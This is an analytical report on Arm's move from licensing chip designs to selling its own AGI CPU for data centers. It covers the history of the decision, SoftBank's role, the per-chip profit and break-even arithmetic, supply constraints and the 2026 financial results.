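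Companies' spending is better evidence that demand is growing. Amazon plans to install tens of millions of Graviton5 cores to run agents, and Haas said that even CPU makers with their own factories had been unable to meet demand. Such a shortage makes it easier for a new seller to find customers.

However, strong demand does not by itself favor selling chips over licensing designs. If AMD's estimate is right, a 10% royalty on half the market would earn Arm $11 billion a year with almost no production costs. Agents make a finished chip more attractive mainly because some buyers need CPUs sooner than they could design them.

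Haas said that customers had pulled Arm towards a chip "even before the agentic stuff took off", so agents don't explain why Arm began the project either. He was answering an analyst who doubted that the market had room for Arm, and his remark makes the project look less like a reaction to a fashion. It also means that the fourfold increase in CPU demand gave Arm a reason to expect more from the chip after the project was under way.

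### Slow growth in phones

Nearly every smartphone already uses Arm's technology, so Arm cannot gain much more of that market. Its phone royalties can grow only if people buy more phones, the chips in them cost more, or Arm charges a higher rate. Child expected the market for chips in phones, consumer electronics and connected devices to grow about 7% a year until FY2031, compared with more than 30% in data centers.

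The risk of depending on phones became clear in 2026. Memory prices rose sharply, making phones more expensive to build, so phone makers began to raise their prices and sales fell. Arm had expected the problem to affect only cheaper phones, but by July Child was seeing it in mid-priced and some expensive models too.

At first, higher royalty rates hid most of the damage. Arm (2026) reported that royalties grew 27% in the last three months of 2025, and they still grew 22% in April to June 2026. Growth fell to 8% in July to September, below the low-teens growth Child had predicted. Royalties that quarter were $670 million, while analysts had expected about $721 million, according to *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (羅, 2026).

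The total understates the weakness because data center royalties doubled in the same quarter. Arm (2025) reported royalties of $620 million a year earlier, so they rose by only $50 million. If data centers had supplied more than $50 million of that $620 million, or about 8%, royalties from everything else must have fallen. Royalties from cars and robots grew 50%, so phones probably did worse than the non-data-center business as a whole.

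Arm launched the AGI CPU before this slowdown, so the slowdown cannot have caused the decision. A more plausible motive is Arm's dependence on phones, which it had long known about. Child expected that, with the help of chip sales, data centers would overtake phones and other consumer devices as Arm's largest source of revenue in FY2030. Even without chip sales, he expected data center revenue to grow fastest, so selling chips would speed up a shift that was already happening.

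Selling chips only partly protects Arm from a memory shortage, because expensive memory can reduce chip sales as well as phone royalties. Servers also need memory, and Child told investors in March that a lack of it was the main obstacle to customers installing Arm's chip. In July he said he expected phone sales to recover and total royalty growth to return to about 20% in the following year.

### How the decision developed

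The earliest evidence of a plan to sell chips predates Haas's appointment as chief executive. In December 2021, he told another Arm executive in a private message that if Arm put a chip on the market, the "rest are hosed", meaning its competitors would be in serious trouble. In February 2022, when he applied for the top job, he showed Arm's board a slide proposing that Arm sell chips or chiplets instead of only designs. Reuters reported that Qualcomm's lawyers presented the message and the slide at the 2024 trial.

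Arm needed a new plan because Nvidia's attempt to buy it collapsed in the same month. The board made Haas chief executive knowing what he had proposed, though this does not prove that it adopted his proposal.

Child told investors in March 2026 that Arm had been exploring the chip market for three years. That means it started in about 2023, the year of its first compute subsystems. Turning a subsystem into a finished chip was still expensive, but Arm could start from a product it was developing for licensees anyway.

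Press reports in May 2024 described a new AI chip division at Arm, with a prototype due by spring 2025 and mass production that autumn. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, acknowledged that Arm was developing AI chips, according to Silicon UK's *ARM Shares Rise Amid Report Meta Will Purchase Its First Chip*. The reports may have been about a different product from the AGI CPU, since "AI chip" often means an accelerator.

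Haas sounded much less certain in court that December. According to Laptop Mag's *Testimony by Arm CEO Rene Haas clashes with a new report*, he said "Qualcomm sells chips, and we don't" and confirmed that Arm did not build them either. He described his earlier messages as the kind of long-term speculation that executives often share. Cyprus Mail's *Arm CEO downplays ambitions to make its own chip in Qualcomm case* (2024) also reports him saying that he was always considering possible strategies.

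These statements were literally true, since Arm had no chip on sale. But according to Child, Arm had by then been exploring the business for well over a year. Haas had a reason to make the plan seem remote, while Qualcomm's lawyers had a reason to make it seem settled, because they were arguing that Arm treated Qualcomm, its customer, as a competitor.

In February 2025, two months after the testimony, the Financial Times reported that Arm would launch its own chip that year and had secured Meta as one of its first customers (Reuters, *Arm secures Meta as first customer for ambitious new chip project*, 2025). Verdict's *Semiconductor designer Arm to launch own chip this year* added that the chip would be a CPU for servers in large data centers, made by TSMC or a similar company. The reporting was right about the customer and the kind of chip, but Arm did not launch the AGI CPU until March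 2026.

By July 2025 Arm was openly discussing complete chips with investors. Its adjusted research and development spending, which excludes share-based pay, rose by about $570 million (42.6%) in FY2026 to $1,911 million. In SoftBank's annual report, Haas attributes the rise to new cores and more compute subsystems as well as the first chip, so the cost of the chip alone is unknown.

He also writes there that Arm has already made much of the investment its chip plans require. This fits Arm's results for July to September 2026, when adjusted research spending rose 17%, according to 凤凰网, a much smaller increase than the year before. Arm had therefore committed a large part of the money before it announced the product.

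### Whether customers pulled Arm into the business

Haas told investors at the launch that customers had "pulled" Arm into selling chips. He said that once customers saw what Arm's compute subsystems could do and how little power they used, they wanted Arm to go further. Child also described customers who would rather buy a chip from Arm than build one from its designs.

Awad gave the fullest account of how the talks with Meta began. He said Arm had decided to concentrate on the few companies that use the most computing power. All the other hyperscalers already had Arm-based processors, so Arm tried to win over Meta, first offering its designs and then compute subsystems. Meta liked them but could not build a CPU itself, and asked where it could get one. The two companies then began discussing a finished chip.

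Arm's contracts support part of this account. Awad said that Meta and other customers had committed to the first two generations of the chip and were helping to define the third. Large companies do not make such commitments just to please a supplier. Arm also had good reason to wait for these commitments, because a chip company that overestimates demand is left with stock it cannot sell.

However, the dates do not fit the idea that customers prompted the move. Haas proposed selling chips in February 2022, but Arm did not introduce the compute subsystems that supposedly led customers to ask for a chip until 2023. In a December 2021 message, Haas discussed how a chip from Arm would affect its competitors and did not mention customers asking for one. Awad's own account begins with Arm looking for a way to sell to Meta.

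At the launch, Victor Chiu of Raymond James asked whether the hyperscalers had first approached Arm's existing customers for a chip and failed to get one. Haas and Awad described their own talks with Meta but did not say whether it had tried other suppliers. In October 2026 a jury found that Arm had intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. The verdict suggests that Arm's chip was not the only one that could have met Meta's needs, but it does not establish which company first suggested Arm's chip.

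Arm's leadership most likely wanted to sell chips and needed a large customer to make the risk acceptable. Meta became that customer, and its needs probably influenced which chip Arm made first and when. Haas's word "pulled" describes that later stage fairly well, but it leaves out his own proposal to the board. The word also makes the move easier to defend to licensees, who would find it harder to object to a customer's request than to a plan to compete with them.

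### SoftBank's part in the decision

SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and returned it to the stock market in 2023. It still owned about 90% of Arm in January 2025, according to Reuters. Outside shareholders could not have stopped Arm from entering the chip business if SoftBank supported it. Son chairs Arm's board, and Haas sits on SoftBank's board and runs one of its subsidiaries, SoftBank Group International.

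Son had strong reasons to support the move. He wanted Arm at the center of a large network of AI data centers. In January 2025 he announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project with OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. Arm is one of the project's technology partners. A company that supplies chips can earn a much larger share of such spending than one that collects royalties.

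Arm has since named OpenAI and Oracle's cloud business as customers for the AGI CPU. Both would need CPUs even without their links to SoftBank, and neither has to buy them from Arm. But OpenAI and Oracle are founding partners of Stargate with SoftBank, so their orders are weaker evidence of independent demand than the commitment from Meta, which is not a founding partner.

SoftBank also bought Ampere, which Oracle had backed. In February 2025, when the purchase was close, Verdict put Ampere's value at about $6.5 billion and called the deal crucial to Arm's chip plans. Laptop Mag also linked the deal to Arm's project. Ampere's engineers have taken server processors from design to sale, experience that Arm lacked. They would be useful to Arm because it relied on an outside chip-design company for some of the work on the first AGI CPU and wants to do more of it itself.

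There is little sign that Ampere's technology went into the AGI CPU, since Arm built the chip from its own compute subsystem. Arm had also been exploring the market for about two years before SoftBank bought Ampere. SoftBank probably saw the purchase as a way to add engineers and products to an existing plan. Ampere belongs to SoftBank rather than to Arm, and Arm has not explained publicly how it and Ampere will divide their work.

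SoftBank supports Arm more directly through a contract for technology licences and design services. The contract brought in $193 million from April to June 2026, about a third of Arm's $574 million in licence revenue and 15% of its total revenue. Child expected about $200 million in each of the following three quarters, which would bring the total for the fiscal year to nearly $800 million.

SoftBank's payments matter more when royalties are weak. Child told analysts in July that he expected licence revenue to make up for any shortfall in royalties during the year, and licence revenue rose sharply the next quarter, to $773 million. If SoftBank paid the expected $200 million, about a quarter of that total came from Arm's majority owner. The contract therefore reduces Arm's dependence on phones while making it more dependent on SoftBank.

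Arm says the contract is separate from the AGI CPU. When an analyst at the launch asked about the payments, Child said the work was meant to address possible demand from Stargate for accelerators. This is plausible, because a CPU and an accelerator are different products and Arm's forecast for the AGI CPU does not include the contract. But engineers who learn to design one complete chip can use much of that experience on another, and Arm does not publish how it divides its staff between the projects.

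The contract also suggests that SoftBank's plans for Arm extend beyond CPUs. Child estimated that the market for data center accelerators would be about $1 trillion in FY2031, roughly ten times his forecast for CPUs. He told investors that Arm would come back to that opportunity another day.

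## What Arm gains and risks on each chip it sells

Arm earns several times as much from selling a chip as from licensing the design of an equally expensive one, so it gains even when its own chip takes a sale from a licensee. Selling chips would hurt Arm if licensees moved many of their other products away from its technology in response, or if Arm could not sell its chips at a good price.

### The $1,000 example

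Child explained this to investors at the launch with a hypothetical data center processor that sells for $1,000. A licensee that builds it around an Arm core pays a royalty of about 5%, so Arm receives $50. A licensee that starts from a compute subsystem pays about twice that rate, so Arm receives $100. Nearly all of the royalty is gross profit in both cases. If Arm sells the chip itself, it receives $1,000 and spends about $500 on making it, which leaves about $500 in gross profit.

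Customers who buy a finished chip don't also pay Arm a royalty, as Awad implied in a joking answer at Arm's press session. The $500 therefore includes what Arm would have earned by licensing the design, and Arm gains the remaining $400 to $450 by making and selling the chip itself.

The first AGI CPU will earn less than this. In July 2026 Arm expected a gross margin in the high 30s to low 40s percent, partly because an outside company had done some of the design work. By November, according to AlphaSense, the range was about 30% to 40%, and 50% was likely only in a later version. Arm would therefore make $300 to $400 in gross profit on a $1,000 chip at first.

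The real chip will probably sell for more than $1,000. At the investor session with Haas, an Arm executive said comparable x86 processors sold for just under $2,000 and Arm's price was probably not far from that. Doubling every price in the example doubles the amounts but leaves their ratios unchanged.

### When Arm's chip replaces a licensee's chip

If a company buys a $1,000 processor from Arm instead of one at the same price from an Arm licensee, Arm loses a royalty of $50 or $100 and gains the gross profit on its own chip. The table shows the result for three gross margins. The last two columns show how many $1,000 chips licensees would have to stop shipping, for each chip Arm sells, to leave Arm no better off.

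| Gross margin on Arm's chip | Gross profit | Gain from replacing a core-licence chip | Gain from replacing a CSS chip | Core-licence chips lost at break-even | CSS chips lost at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (long-term target) | $500 | $450 | $400 | 10 | 5 |
| 40% | $400 | $350 | $300 | 8 | 4 |
| 30% | $300 | $250 | $200 | 6 | 3 |

Direct replacement is profitable for Arm even at the lowest margin. Child didn't expect many licensees to give up their own designs and buy Arm's chip, but he said each one that did would add to Arm's profit.

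If the licensee also had a gross margin of 50%, it would lose $500 of gross profit on a lost sale, while Arm would lose only $50 or $100 in royalties. That gives the licensee a reason to depend less on Arm, and it may do so in other products as well as the one that competes with Arm's chip. A company that sells server processors may also sell phone, car or networking chips, and Arm collects royalties on those too, so the last two columns matter more than the two before them.

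### The break-even formula

Arm comes out ahead over a given period if

S × P × m − C > L × Q × r + F

The left side is what Arm gains, where S is the number of chips it sells, P is their price, m is the gross margin and C is the chip business's running costs not counted in gross profit. The right side is what Arm loses, where L is the number of chips that licensees no longer ship with Arm's technology, Q is their price, r is the royalty rate and F is the licence fees Arm also loses.

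The table assumes that both kinds of chip cost the same and that C and F are zero. The formula then simplifies to L/S < m/r, and with a 50% margin and a 5% royalty, m/r is ten. The table also assumes that the chips Arm sells are extra sales for Arm, and that the licensees would have kept using its technology if Arm had not sold chips.

Prices are rarely equal in practice. A $2,000 AGI CPU with a 40% margin earns Arm $800, as much as 160 phone chips that sell for $100 each and carry a 5% royalty. But phone chips sell in far larger numbers. If a licensee moved 100 million of them a year away from Arm, Arm would lose $500 million in annual royalties. To make up for that, it would have to sell 625,000 AGI CPUs a year, worth $1.25 billion.

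Licence fees can also change the result. In FY2026 Arm took in 88 cents of licence and other revenue for every dollar of royalties. If a departing licensee paid fees in the same proportion, each lost core-licence chip would cost Arm about $94 instead of $50, and at a 40% margin the break-even number would fall from eight to just over four. This estimate is pessimistic because the 88 cents include SoftBank's payments for design services.

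C covers the engineers who design the chip and the staff who sell it and support customers. Ian Thornton, a vice president in investor relations at Arm, told SoftBank's shareholders that Arm already had almost all of these costs (SoftBank Group, *Arm Business Briefing Q&A*, 2026). If so, most of the gross profit on the next chip will reach operating profit, and selling it makes sense even at a 30% margin. But Arm would not have all these costs if it had stayed out of selling chips, so any judgment of whether the whole move paid off should include them.

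Higher royalty rates make licensees more costly to lose. Arm's newer compute subsystems earn royalties of more than 10%. At a 15% rate, Arm's profit on a chip it sells at a 40% margin would replace the lost royalties on fewer than three licensee chips of the same price.

Royalties from a design are also likely to last longer than income from a chip order. Haas expected buyers to replace the AGI CPU after about five years, and Arm will have to win each new order against AMD, Intel and its own licensees. A licensee's design can bring in royalties for a decade or more without Arm having to make another sale.

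### Unsold chips and lower prices

When a licensee's chip fails, Arm misses out on royalties but has not paid to make the chip. When Arm sells its own chips, it pays the manufacturer before it sells them. At a 40% margin, a $1,000 chip costs $600 to make, so each unsold chip wipes out the profit on one and a half sold chips. Arm would have to sell 60% of the chips it made to recover the cost of making them, or 70% if the margin were 30%. Advance orders reduce this risk.

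Price competition would also hurt Arm more as a seller than as a licensor. If Arm had to cut a chip's price from $1,000 to $900, its gross profit would fall by a quarter, from $400 to $300. If a licensee made the same cut, Arm would lose $5 or $10 in royalties. Arm's costs can also rise. In November, its management said that memory prices and other supply problems could reduce margins, according to AlphaSense.

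### The profit targets for fiscal 2031

Child gave separate FY2031 targets for the two businesses. Most of the margin targets are minimums, and the table uses them as if Arm met them exactly.

| | IP business | Chips | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Gross margin | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Gross profit | $9.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $17.4 billion |
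| Adjusted operating margin | 65% | 30% | 44% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.0 billion |

In FY2031, chips would supply 60% of revenue but only about 41% of operating profit. Arm's combined gross margin would be far below the adjusted 97.9% that 凤凰网 reported for July to September 2026. Its operating margin would hardly change from that quarter's 44.2%, because Arm expects revenue to grow much faster than its spending on engineers and other overheads. That spending would fall from 54% of revenue in the quarter to about 26% in FY2031.

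Thornton told SoftBank's shareholders that chips would contribute about $3 of the expected $9 in adjusted earnings per share and the IP business about $6, which puts the chip share at a third instead of 41%. Rounding may explain some of the difference, and an IP margin above the minimum would explain more. Even $3 would be well above the $1.77 per share that the whole company earned in FY2026, according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

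Arm's chip business looks more profitable than it would as a separate company, which would have to pay to license Arm's designs. At a 10% royalty for Arm's compute subsystems (CSS), it would owe Arm $1.5 billion on sales of $15 billion. That would cut its operating profit from $4.5 billion to $3 billion and its operating margin from 30% to 20%. If licensees could have won the same customers with chips built from those subsystems, $3 billion is the better measure of what selling chips adds to Arm's profit. If the buyers would otherwise have chosen x86, Arm would have received no royalty, and the full $4.5 billion is new profit.

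The plan therefore still depends on the IP business. At these margins, Arm needs about $3.30 of chip sales to replace the operating profit from one dollar of lost IP revenue. Child expects royalties to grow by 20% a year on average until FY2031, which would take them to about $6.5 billion. If they grew by 15% a year instead, they would reach about $5.3 billion, and Arm would need roughly $4 billion more in chip sales to make up the lost profit. Royalties grew only 8% in July to September 2026. Goldman Sachs kept its advice to sell the shares after that, and 羅 reports that it said investors would watch the outlook for royalties, the phone market and the supply of AGI CPUs.

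### How much IP revenue Arm could lose

If Arm met its chip targets, the chip business would pay for itself unless it cost Arm more than about $4.5 billion a year in IP revenue, or 45% of the $10 billion IP target. This assumes that Arm's spending stays the same when a licensee leaves, which is roughly right. If Qualcomm stopped using a core that MediaTek still licensed, Arm would have to spend almost as much as before on developing it. If Arm could somehow cut its IP costs in line with revenue, the break-even point would rise to $6.9 billion.

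A loss of $4.5 billion would be about 70% of the royalties Child forecasts. It equals a 10% royalty on $45 billion of chips, or a 5% royalty on about $90 billion, and he expects the whole data center CPU market to be a little over $100 billion. Arm could not plausibly lose that much from data center licensees alone, so phone and car chip makers would have to leave as well.

The safety margin shrinks quickly if the chip business does worse than planned. Child's targets allow $3 billion a year for the chip business's own engineers and other overheads, which is the difference between its gross and operating profit. The next table keeps that amount fixed.

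| Chip sales | Gross margin | Operating profit from chips | IP revenue Arm could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 50% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion (45%) |
| $15 billion | 40% | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion (30%) |
| $15 billion | 30% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion (15%) |
| $7.5 billion | 50% | $0.75 billion | $0.76 billion (8%) |

Arm could probably save some of the $3 billion if sales were only half the target, so the last row may understate its profit. Even so, profit depends heavily on volume. Arm's five largest customers supplied about 57% of its revenue in FY2026, or 11% each on average. At the same share in FY2031, an average customer in this group would bring in about $1.1 billion in IP revenue. Losing that customer would more than cancel the profit on $7.5 billion of chip sales, but would cancel only a quarter of the profit on $15 billion.

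Direct replacement looks much less dangerous by the same measure. If all $15 billion of Arm's chips replaced licensees' chips of equal price, Arm would lose between $750 million and $1.5 billion in royalties but still be at least $3 billion better off.

### Whether the two businesses strengthen each other

Child told investors that the chip business was "compounding and not cannibalizing" (taking sales from) the IP business. His forecast adds the two businesses together, $10 billion and $15 billion, with no visible deduction for lost royalties. For the businesses to do more than add up, selling chips would have to bring in more royalties than Arm would otherwise receive.

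Haas described how this could happen with SAP, a software company that plans to run its programs on AGI CPUs in its own data centers. If SAP needs more capacity, it can rent Arm-based servers from Amazon, which will then need more Graviton chips, on which Arm collects royalties. This reasoning makes sense for a company moving from x86, because once its software runs on Arm, it can use any cloud's Arm-based servers. The reasoning is weaker for the 10,000 companies that already rent such servers. If one of them buys AGI CPUs, it may rent less from Amazon, so Amazon would not earn more, although Arm still would overall.

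Analysts were not convinced that Arm's chip and licensing businesses would stay separate. At the session with Haas, Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked how Arm could be so sure there was no cannibalization, since a chip Arm sold could replace one from Nvidia. He accepted that Arm might still gain from this. Haas and Awad answered that the market was large and underserved. This suggests that direct replacement will be limited, but the arithmetic shows that Arm can tolerate it anyway. Their answer doesn't explain why a licensee that loses sales to Arm would keep using Arm's technology in other products.

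The claim that there is room for everyone is also weaker during a shortage. Even if demand for CPUs is growing, when chip makers can't get enough manufacturing capacity or memory, Arm's chip might use supplies that would otherwise have gone to its licensees. Arm's head of operations told investors that its needs were small for its suppliers, which is a fair answer for the first $1 billion of sales but less so for $15 billion.

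A questioner at SoftBank Group's shareholder briefing raised the wider concern of neutrality, calling it the beauty of Arm's business model. Thornton answered that Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not sell their processors to others, and that the $15 billion target assumed these three would buy no chips from Arm. That assumption is Arm's best argument that chip sales won't cannibalize its royalties, because AlphaSense reports that the three are its largest sources of data center royalties. If it holds, Arm can reach its target without persuading any of them to give up their own chips.

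TechDefused's *Arm's record quarter exposes the tension* nevertheless describes the three as both licensees and competitors of Arm. They do compete with Arm in a limited sense, because they rent out computing power that a customer could instead get by buying AGI CPUs. At Arm's press session, Awad said the company would "absolutely" like all of them to buy the chip, though he expected many to continue with their own designs. Thornton's answer is less convincing for companies that sell processors to others. He thought Nvidia seemed to prefer selling whole systems, but Nvidia and Qualcomm both have processors that could compete for the buyers Arm is counting on.

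Haas pointed to compute subsystems as a precedent. When Arm introduced them, investors asked whether it was competing with its customers and whether customers would hate the idea, yet many customers went on to license them. The precedent is only partly reassuring for Arm, because the AGI CPU can take chip sales away from licensees. A compute subsystem replaced some of the work of a licensee's engineers, but the licensee still sold the chip and kept the profit.

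Licensees have shown no sign of a general retreat since the launch. In its July earnings call, Arm reported that existing customers, including some of the largest hyperscalers and phone makers, had renewed long-term licences. In the next quarter it signed three more Total Access agreements and four more CSS licences. Licence revenue was about $100 million higher than management had expected, partly because customers made long-term commitments earlier than planned. Those customers may have been confident in Arm or wanted to secure their terms before its chip business grew, but either way they expect to keep using its designs for years.

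This evidence is encouraging but early. Arm had not yet delivered a commercial chip, so no licensee had lost a sale to one already on the market. Designing a new core and the chip around it can take four years or more, so a licensee that decided in March 2026 to replace Arm's technology might still be paying royalties in 2030. Its departure would probably show up first in licence renewals. Child plans to report chip sales separately once they reach 10% of revenue, which he expects in FY2028. Investors will then be able to compare them with royalties and licence fees.

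## Making the chips and reaching the $15 billion forecast

Arm expects its chip sales to grow from nothing in FY2026 to $15 billion in FY2031. To get there, it has to take on work that its licensees used to do, such as booking factory capacity months ahead, paying to have the chips made and supporting them after customers install them. In 2026 customers wanted more AGI CPUs than Arm's suppliers had promised to make, so the early forecasts depended mainly on supply.

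### What a chip seller has to arrange

When a licensee sells a chip, the licensee deals with the foundry and other manufacturers, and Arm receives a royalty. For the AGI CPU, Arm has to secure enough of everything needed to make the chip, either directly or through a contractor.

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Wafers | Discs of silicon on which TSMC prints many chiplets at once |
| Substrates | Small, dense circuit boards that connect the chiplets to the server's main board |
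| Packaging | Mounting the two chiplets on a substrate and enclosing them |
| Test capacity | Time on machines that find faulty chips before they ship |
| Memory | Separate modules that a server needs before its processor can do anything |

These have to arrive together and in matching quantities. If Arm has enough wafers for 500,000 chips but enough substrates for only 400,000, it can deliver 400,000 and has paid for silicon it cannot use yet. Timm Schulze-Melander of Rothschild & Co Redburn asked in July whether Arm could have 99% of what it needed and still fail because it lacked one small component. Haas replied that no single part posed such a risk and that Arm knew its suppliers' capabilities well.

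Memory supply can limit Arm's sales even when its own suppliers deliver on time, because a customer who cannot get memory modules has little reason to buy the processors. Each AGI CPU has twelve memory channels, so 500,000 chips need at least six million modules to run at full speed.

At the March investor session with Haas, Arm's head of operations, Eric Hayes, said the supply for the start of production was "locked up very well". Suppliers had spoken directly to Arm's customers and were confident the chips would sell. Haas added that he had told C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, about the plan very early. These preparations seem to have secured enough supply for the first $1 billion of chips, but they did not cover the extra demand Arm reported within two months.

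When Vivek Arya asked in July why Arm could not find more supply, Haas told him that many companies were struggling to secure even $50 million more. *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, described a similar problem in the company's data center business to analysts in November: "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue." Arm is also at a disadvantage as a newcomer. According to AlphaSense, Arm's management acknowledged that AMD had bought capacity in advance and had long-established relationships with suppliers. Arm has worked with TSMC for decades too, but mostly to make sure its designs suited TSMC's factories, not as a large buyer of wafers.

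Arm has to order much of this before it knows how many chips it will sell, because turning a blank wafer into a tested chip takes months. Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026), its report for April to June, lists the development of finished chips and the difficulty of forecasting demand for new products among the risks to its results. The balance sheet in that report has no separate line for inventory (stocks of finished and half-finished goods), so Arm probably held little at the end of June. It may still have agreed to buy a lot without the balance sheet showing it, since an agreement to buy wafers is not normally recorded as a debt until the supplier delivers them.

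A chip seller also pays its suppliers before its customers pay it. Suppose Arm sells $1 billion of chips in a year at a 35% gross margin, which cost $650 million to make, and pays for them six months before it receives the money. On average this ties up $325 million. Arm can easily afford that, since it had $3.62 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). With sales of $15 billion at a 50% margin, the same delay would tie up $3.75 billion, more than Arm had in September. Profits from the IP business could cover much of this, and Arm could ask customers for deposits. But it would need the money while sales were growing, before the profits from those sales arrived.

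Arm has to support its chips after delivery for as long as customers use them, which will probably be about five years. That means replacing faulty chips, fixing errors in the firmware that starts the server, and working out why a program runs more slowly than expected. When a licensee sells chips based on Arm's designs, the licensee's engineers do this work. Arm keeps the work manageable by selling to a few large companies that have many engineers of their own, though each of them can demand more attention than a small customer could.

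### Export rules and sales to China

The United States and other governments restrict exports of some advanced chips, especially to China. Arm already had to follow such rules when it licensed designs, but its licensees were responsible for exporting the chips they made. Arm now also has to check the rules for finished chips.

In March an analyst asked Haas whether China could be as big a market for the AGI CPU as the United States. Haas gave no estimate but said the chip suited Chinese buyers for the same reasons it suited others and, as far as Arm understood the rules, nothing about it would trigger export controls. Arm had no Chinese customers to announce at the time. In July Arm said it had several, but it did not name them or disclose their share of demand.

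If governments tightened the rules, Arm could lose these orders after it had paid for the chips. The AGI CPU is a merchant chip, so Arm could offer the unsold chips to other customers and would probably find buyers while CPUs were scarce. A ban would do more damage once supply had caught up with demand, or if Chinese companies accounted for a large part of the $15 billion. Arm has not published a forecast by country.

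### Why the first chips earn less

An outside design-services firm worked on the first AGI CPU. Such firms are often called ASIC companies, after the custom chips (application-specific integrated circuits) they develop. Arm has not publicly named the firm or listed its tasks. ASIC companies commonly turn a customer's design into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, then plan the package and the tests. Some also order the wafers and deliver finished chips at an agreed price.

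Using an outside firm let Arm enter the business before it had a full team of its own, but it lowers Arm's gross margin. A one-time payment for design work would normally count as research and development, which isn't deducted when calculating gross margin. Since Arm links its lower gross margin to the outside work, it probably pays the firm something for every chip.

In July, Arm forecast a gross margin in the high 30s to low 40s percent for both its first quarter of sales and FY2028. It hoped to reach 50% within a couple of years by doing more of the outside firm's work itself. If a chip sells for $2,000, raising the margin from 40% to 50% would require cutting the cost of making it from $1,200 to $1,000.

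Doing the work in-house also requires more engineers and expensive emulation, in which special machines imitate a chip so that engineers can test it before it exists. Child told analysts that the cost of these tools was still hard to predict because Arm had only been doing this kind of work for a year or two. These costs count as research and development, so some of the improvement in gross margin will come from moving costs to another line of the accounts. The change pays off only at high volume. A saving of $200 per chip is worth $100 million a year on 500,000 chips and $1 billion on five million.

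Rising supplier prices are a more likely reason than the outside firm's fees alone for the drop in expected gross margin to about 30% to 40% by November, because Arm already knew about those fees in July. When Joe Quatrochi of Wells Fargo asked that month whether sales beyond the first $1 billion would earn less, Arm left its forecast unchanged but said it was still working out how to absorb recent price increases and whether to pass them on. On $2 billion of sales, a drop in margin from 40% to 35% would cost Arm $100 million in gross profit.

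Arm could also improve its margin by charging more. If a chip that costs $1,200 to make sold for $2,400 instead of $2,000, the margin would rise from 40% to 50% without any cut in costs. A shortage makes it easier to raise prices, but higher prices would reduce the saving that Arm promises its customers. Arm expects to reach 50% with a later version, which would have a new price and a different division of the design work.

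### From demand to purchase orders

Arm's public forecasts for the first two years of chip sales rose during 2026, but the company did not always measure the same thing.

| 2026 | Demand | Supply | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Several committed customers, no total | Secured for the start of production | About $1 billion in FY2028 |
| May | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion over FY2027 and FY2028 |
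| July | More than $2 billion | Manufacturing capacity for $1 billion | Growing confidence in more than $1 billion |
| November | Purchase orders from several customers, no total | Still expanding, no total | Growing confidence in up to $2 billion over FY2027 and FY2028 |

Demand doubled between March and May, but supply did not. Quartz (2026) reported that Arm's shares fell 5.6% before trading opened on the day after its May results, although quarterly profit had risen to $313 million from $210 million a year earlier. Investors worried that Arm could not make enough AGI CPUs to fill its orders, and Haas had acknowledged that supply became a constraint beyond the first $1 billion.

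In late July Arm still had firm capacity for only $1 billion. It was more optimistic about getting the rest, and Child said it had made progress on additional supply, customer mix and commercial terms. Customer mix matters because Arm can choose whom to serve first in a shortage. It would make sense to favor buyers who already have memory for their servers or who pay early.

The November announcement was stronger in one way, because purchase orders are firmer than demand. A customer may express interest in far more chips than it buys, and in a shortage some companies ask several suppliers for the same quantity and cancel what they do not need. There is no sign that this has happened to Arm. A purchase order commits the customer to something, but how much is less clear. In March, David Gibson of MST Financial asked whether Arm's agreements set minimum quantities and fixed prices. Haas answered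 that Arm had been conservative and that Child would not have let it publish numbers he doubted, which did not settle either point.

The orders run to the end of calendar 2027, according to 羅. FY2028 ends on 31 March 2028, so Arm may still have to find orders for that year's final quarter. Arm also describes $2 billion as the most it expects over the two years. Every quarter it has reported rising confidence, but it has not said how confident it was at the start. From the available evidence, $1 billion looks likely and $2 billion only possible, mainly because Arm has never announced that it has secured the supply for the second billion.

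### Samples and commercial deliveries

In March 2026 Awad told investors that Arm was providing samples of the chip and would begin production by the end of the year. In July Arm announced that it had delivered "initial product" to multiple customers. Customers use early chips like these to check that their servers work, adapt their software and measure performance before they install large numbers.

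Arm plans to begin commercial deliveries in the last quarter of FY2027, from January to March 2027, and management said in November that any earlier shipments would not be significant. The July deliveries therefore show that customers can test the chip, but not that Arm can supply it in quantity.

The schedule has held up well so far. Production by the end of 2026 fits with deliveries early in 2027, and in November Arm said they were on track. Eight months without an announced delay is a good sign for a company shipping its first server processor. The schedule will be harder to keep when suppliers have to produce tens of thousands of chips a month. Chip revenue of $1.9 billion in FY2028 would average $475 million a quarter, or about a third of Arm's total revenue in July to September 2026.

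Arm plans to provide samples of the chip's second version in 2027. If it takes as long as the first to go from samples to commercial deliveries, customers will receive it in quantity sometime in 2028. In that case, most of the chips Arm sells in FY2028 will be the first version, which has a lower margin.

### The November results

The revenue Arm reported on 4 November included no commercial sales of the AGI CPU, but the results affect how investors judge its plan to sell chips. Total revenue and adjusted earnings beat the analysts' forecasts that 羅 lists, while royalties fell short.

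| July to September 2026 | Result | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1,443 million | $1,380 million |
| Licence and other revenue | $773 million | $625 million |
| Royalties | $670 million | $721 million |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.52 | $0.47 |

Hsiao points out in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (2026) that the shortfall matters because royalties are Arm's recurring income. Licence revenue depends on when customers sign large contracts, so a strong quarter is a weaker guide to the next one. The quarter's licence revenue also included $209 million from SoftBank, about 27% of the total. A steadier measure, the annual value of Arm's licence contracts, rose 12% to $1.79 billion.

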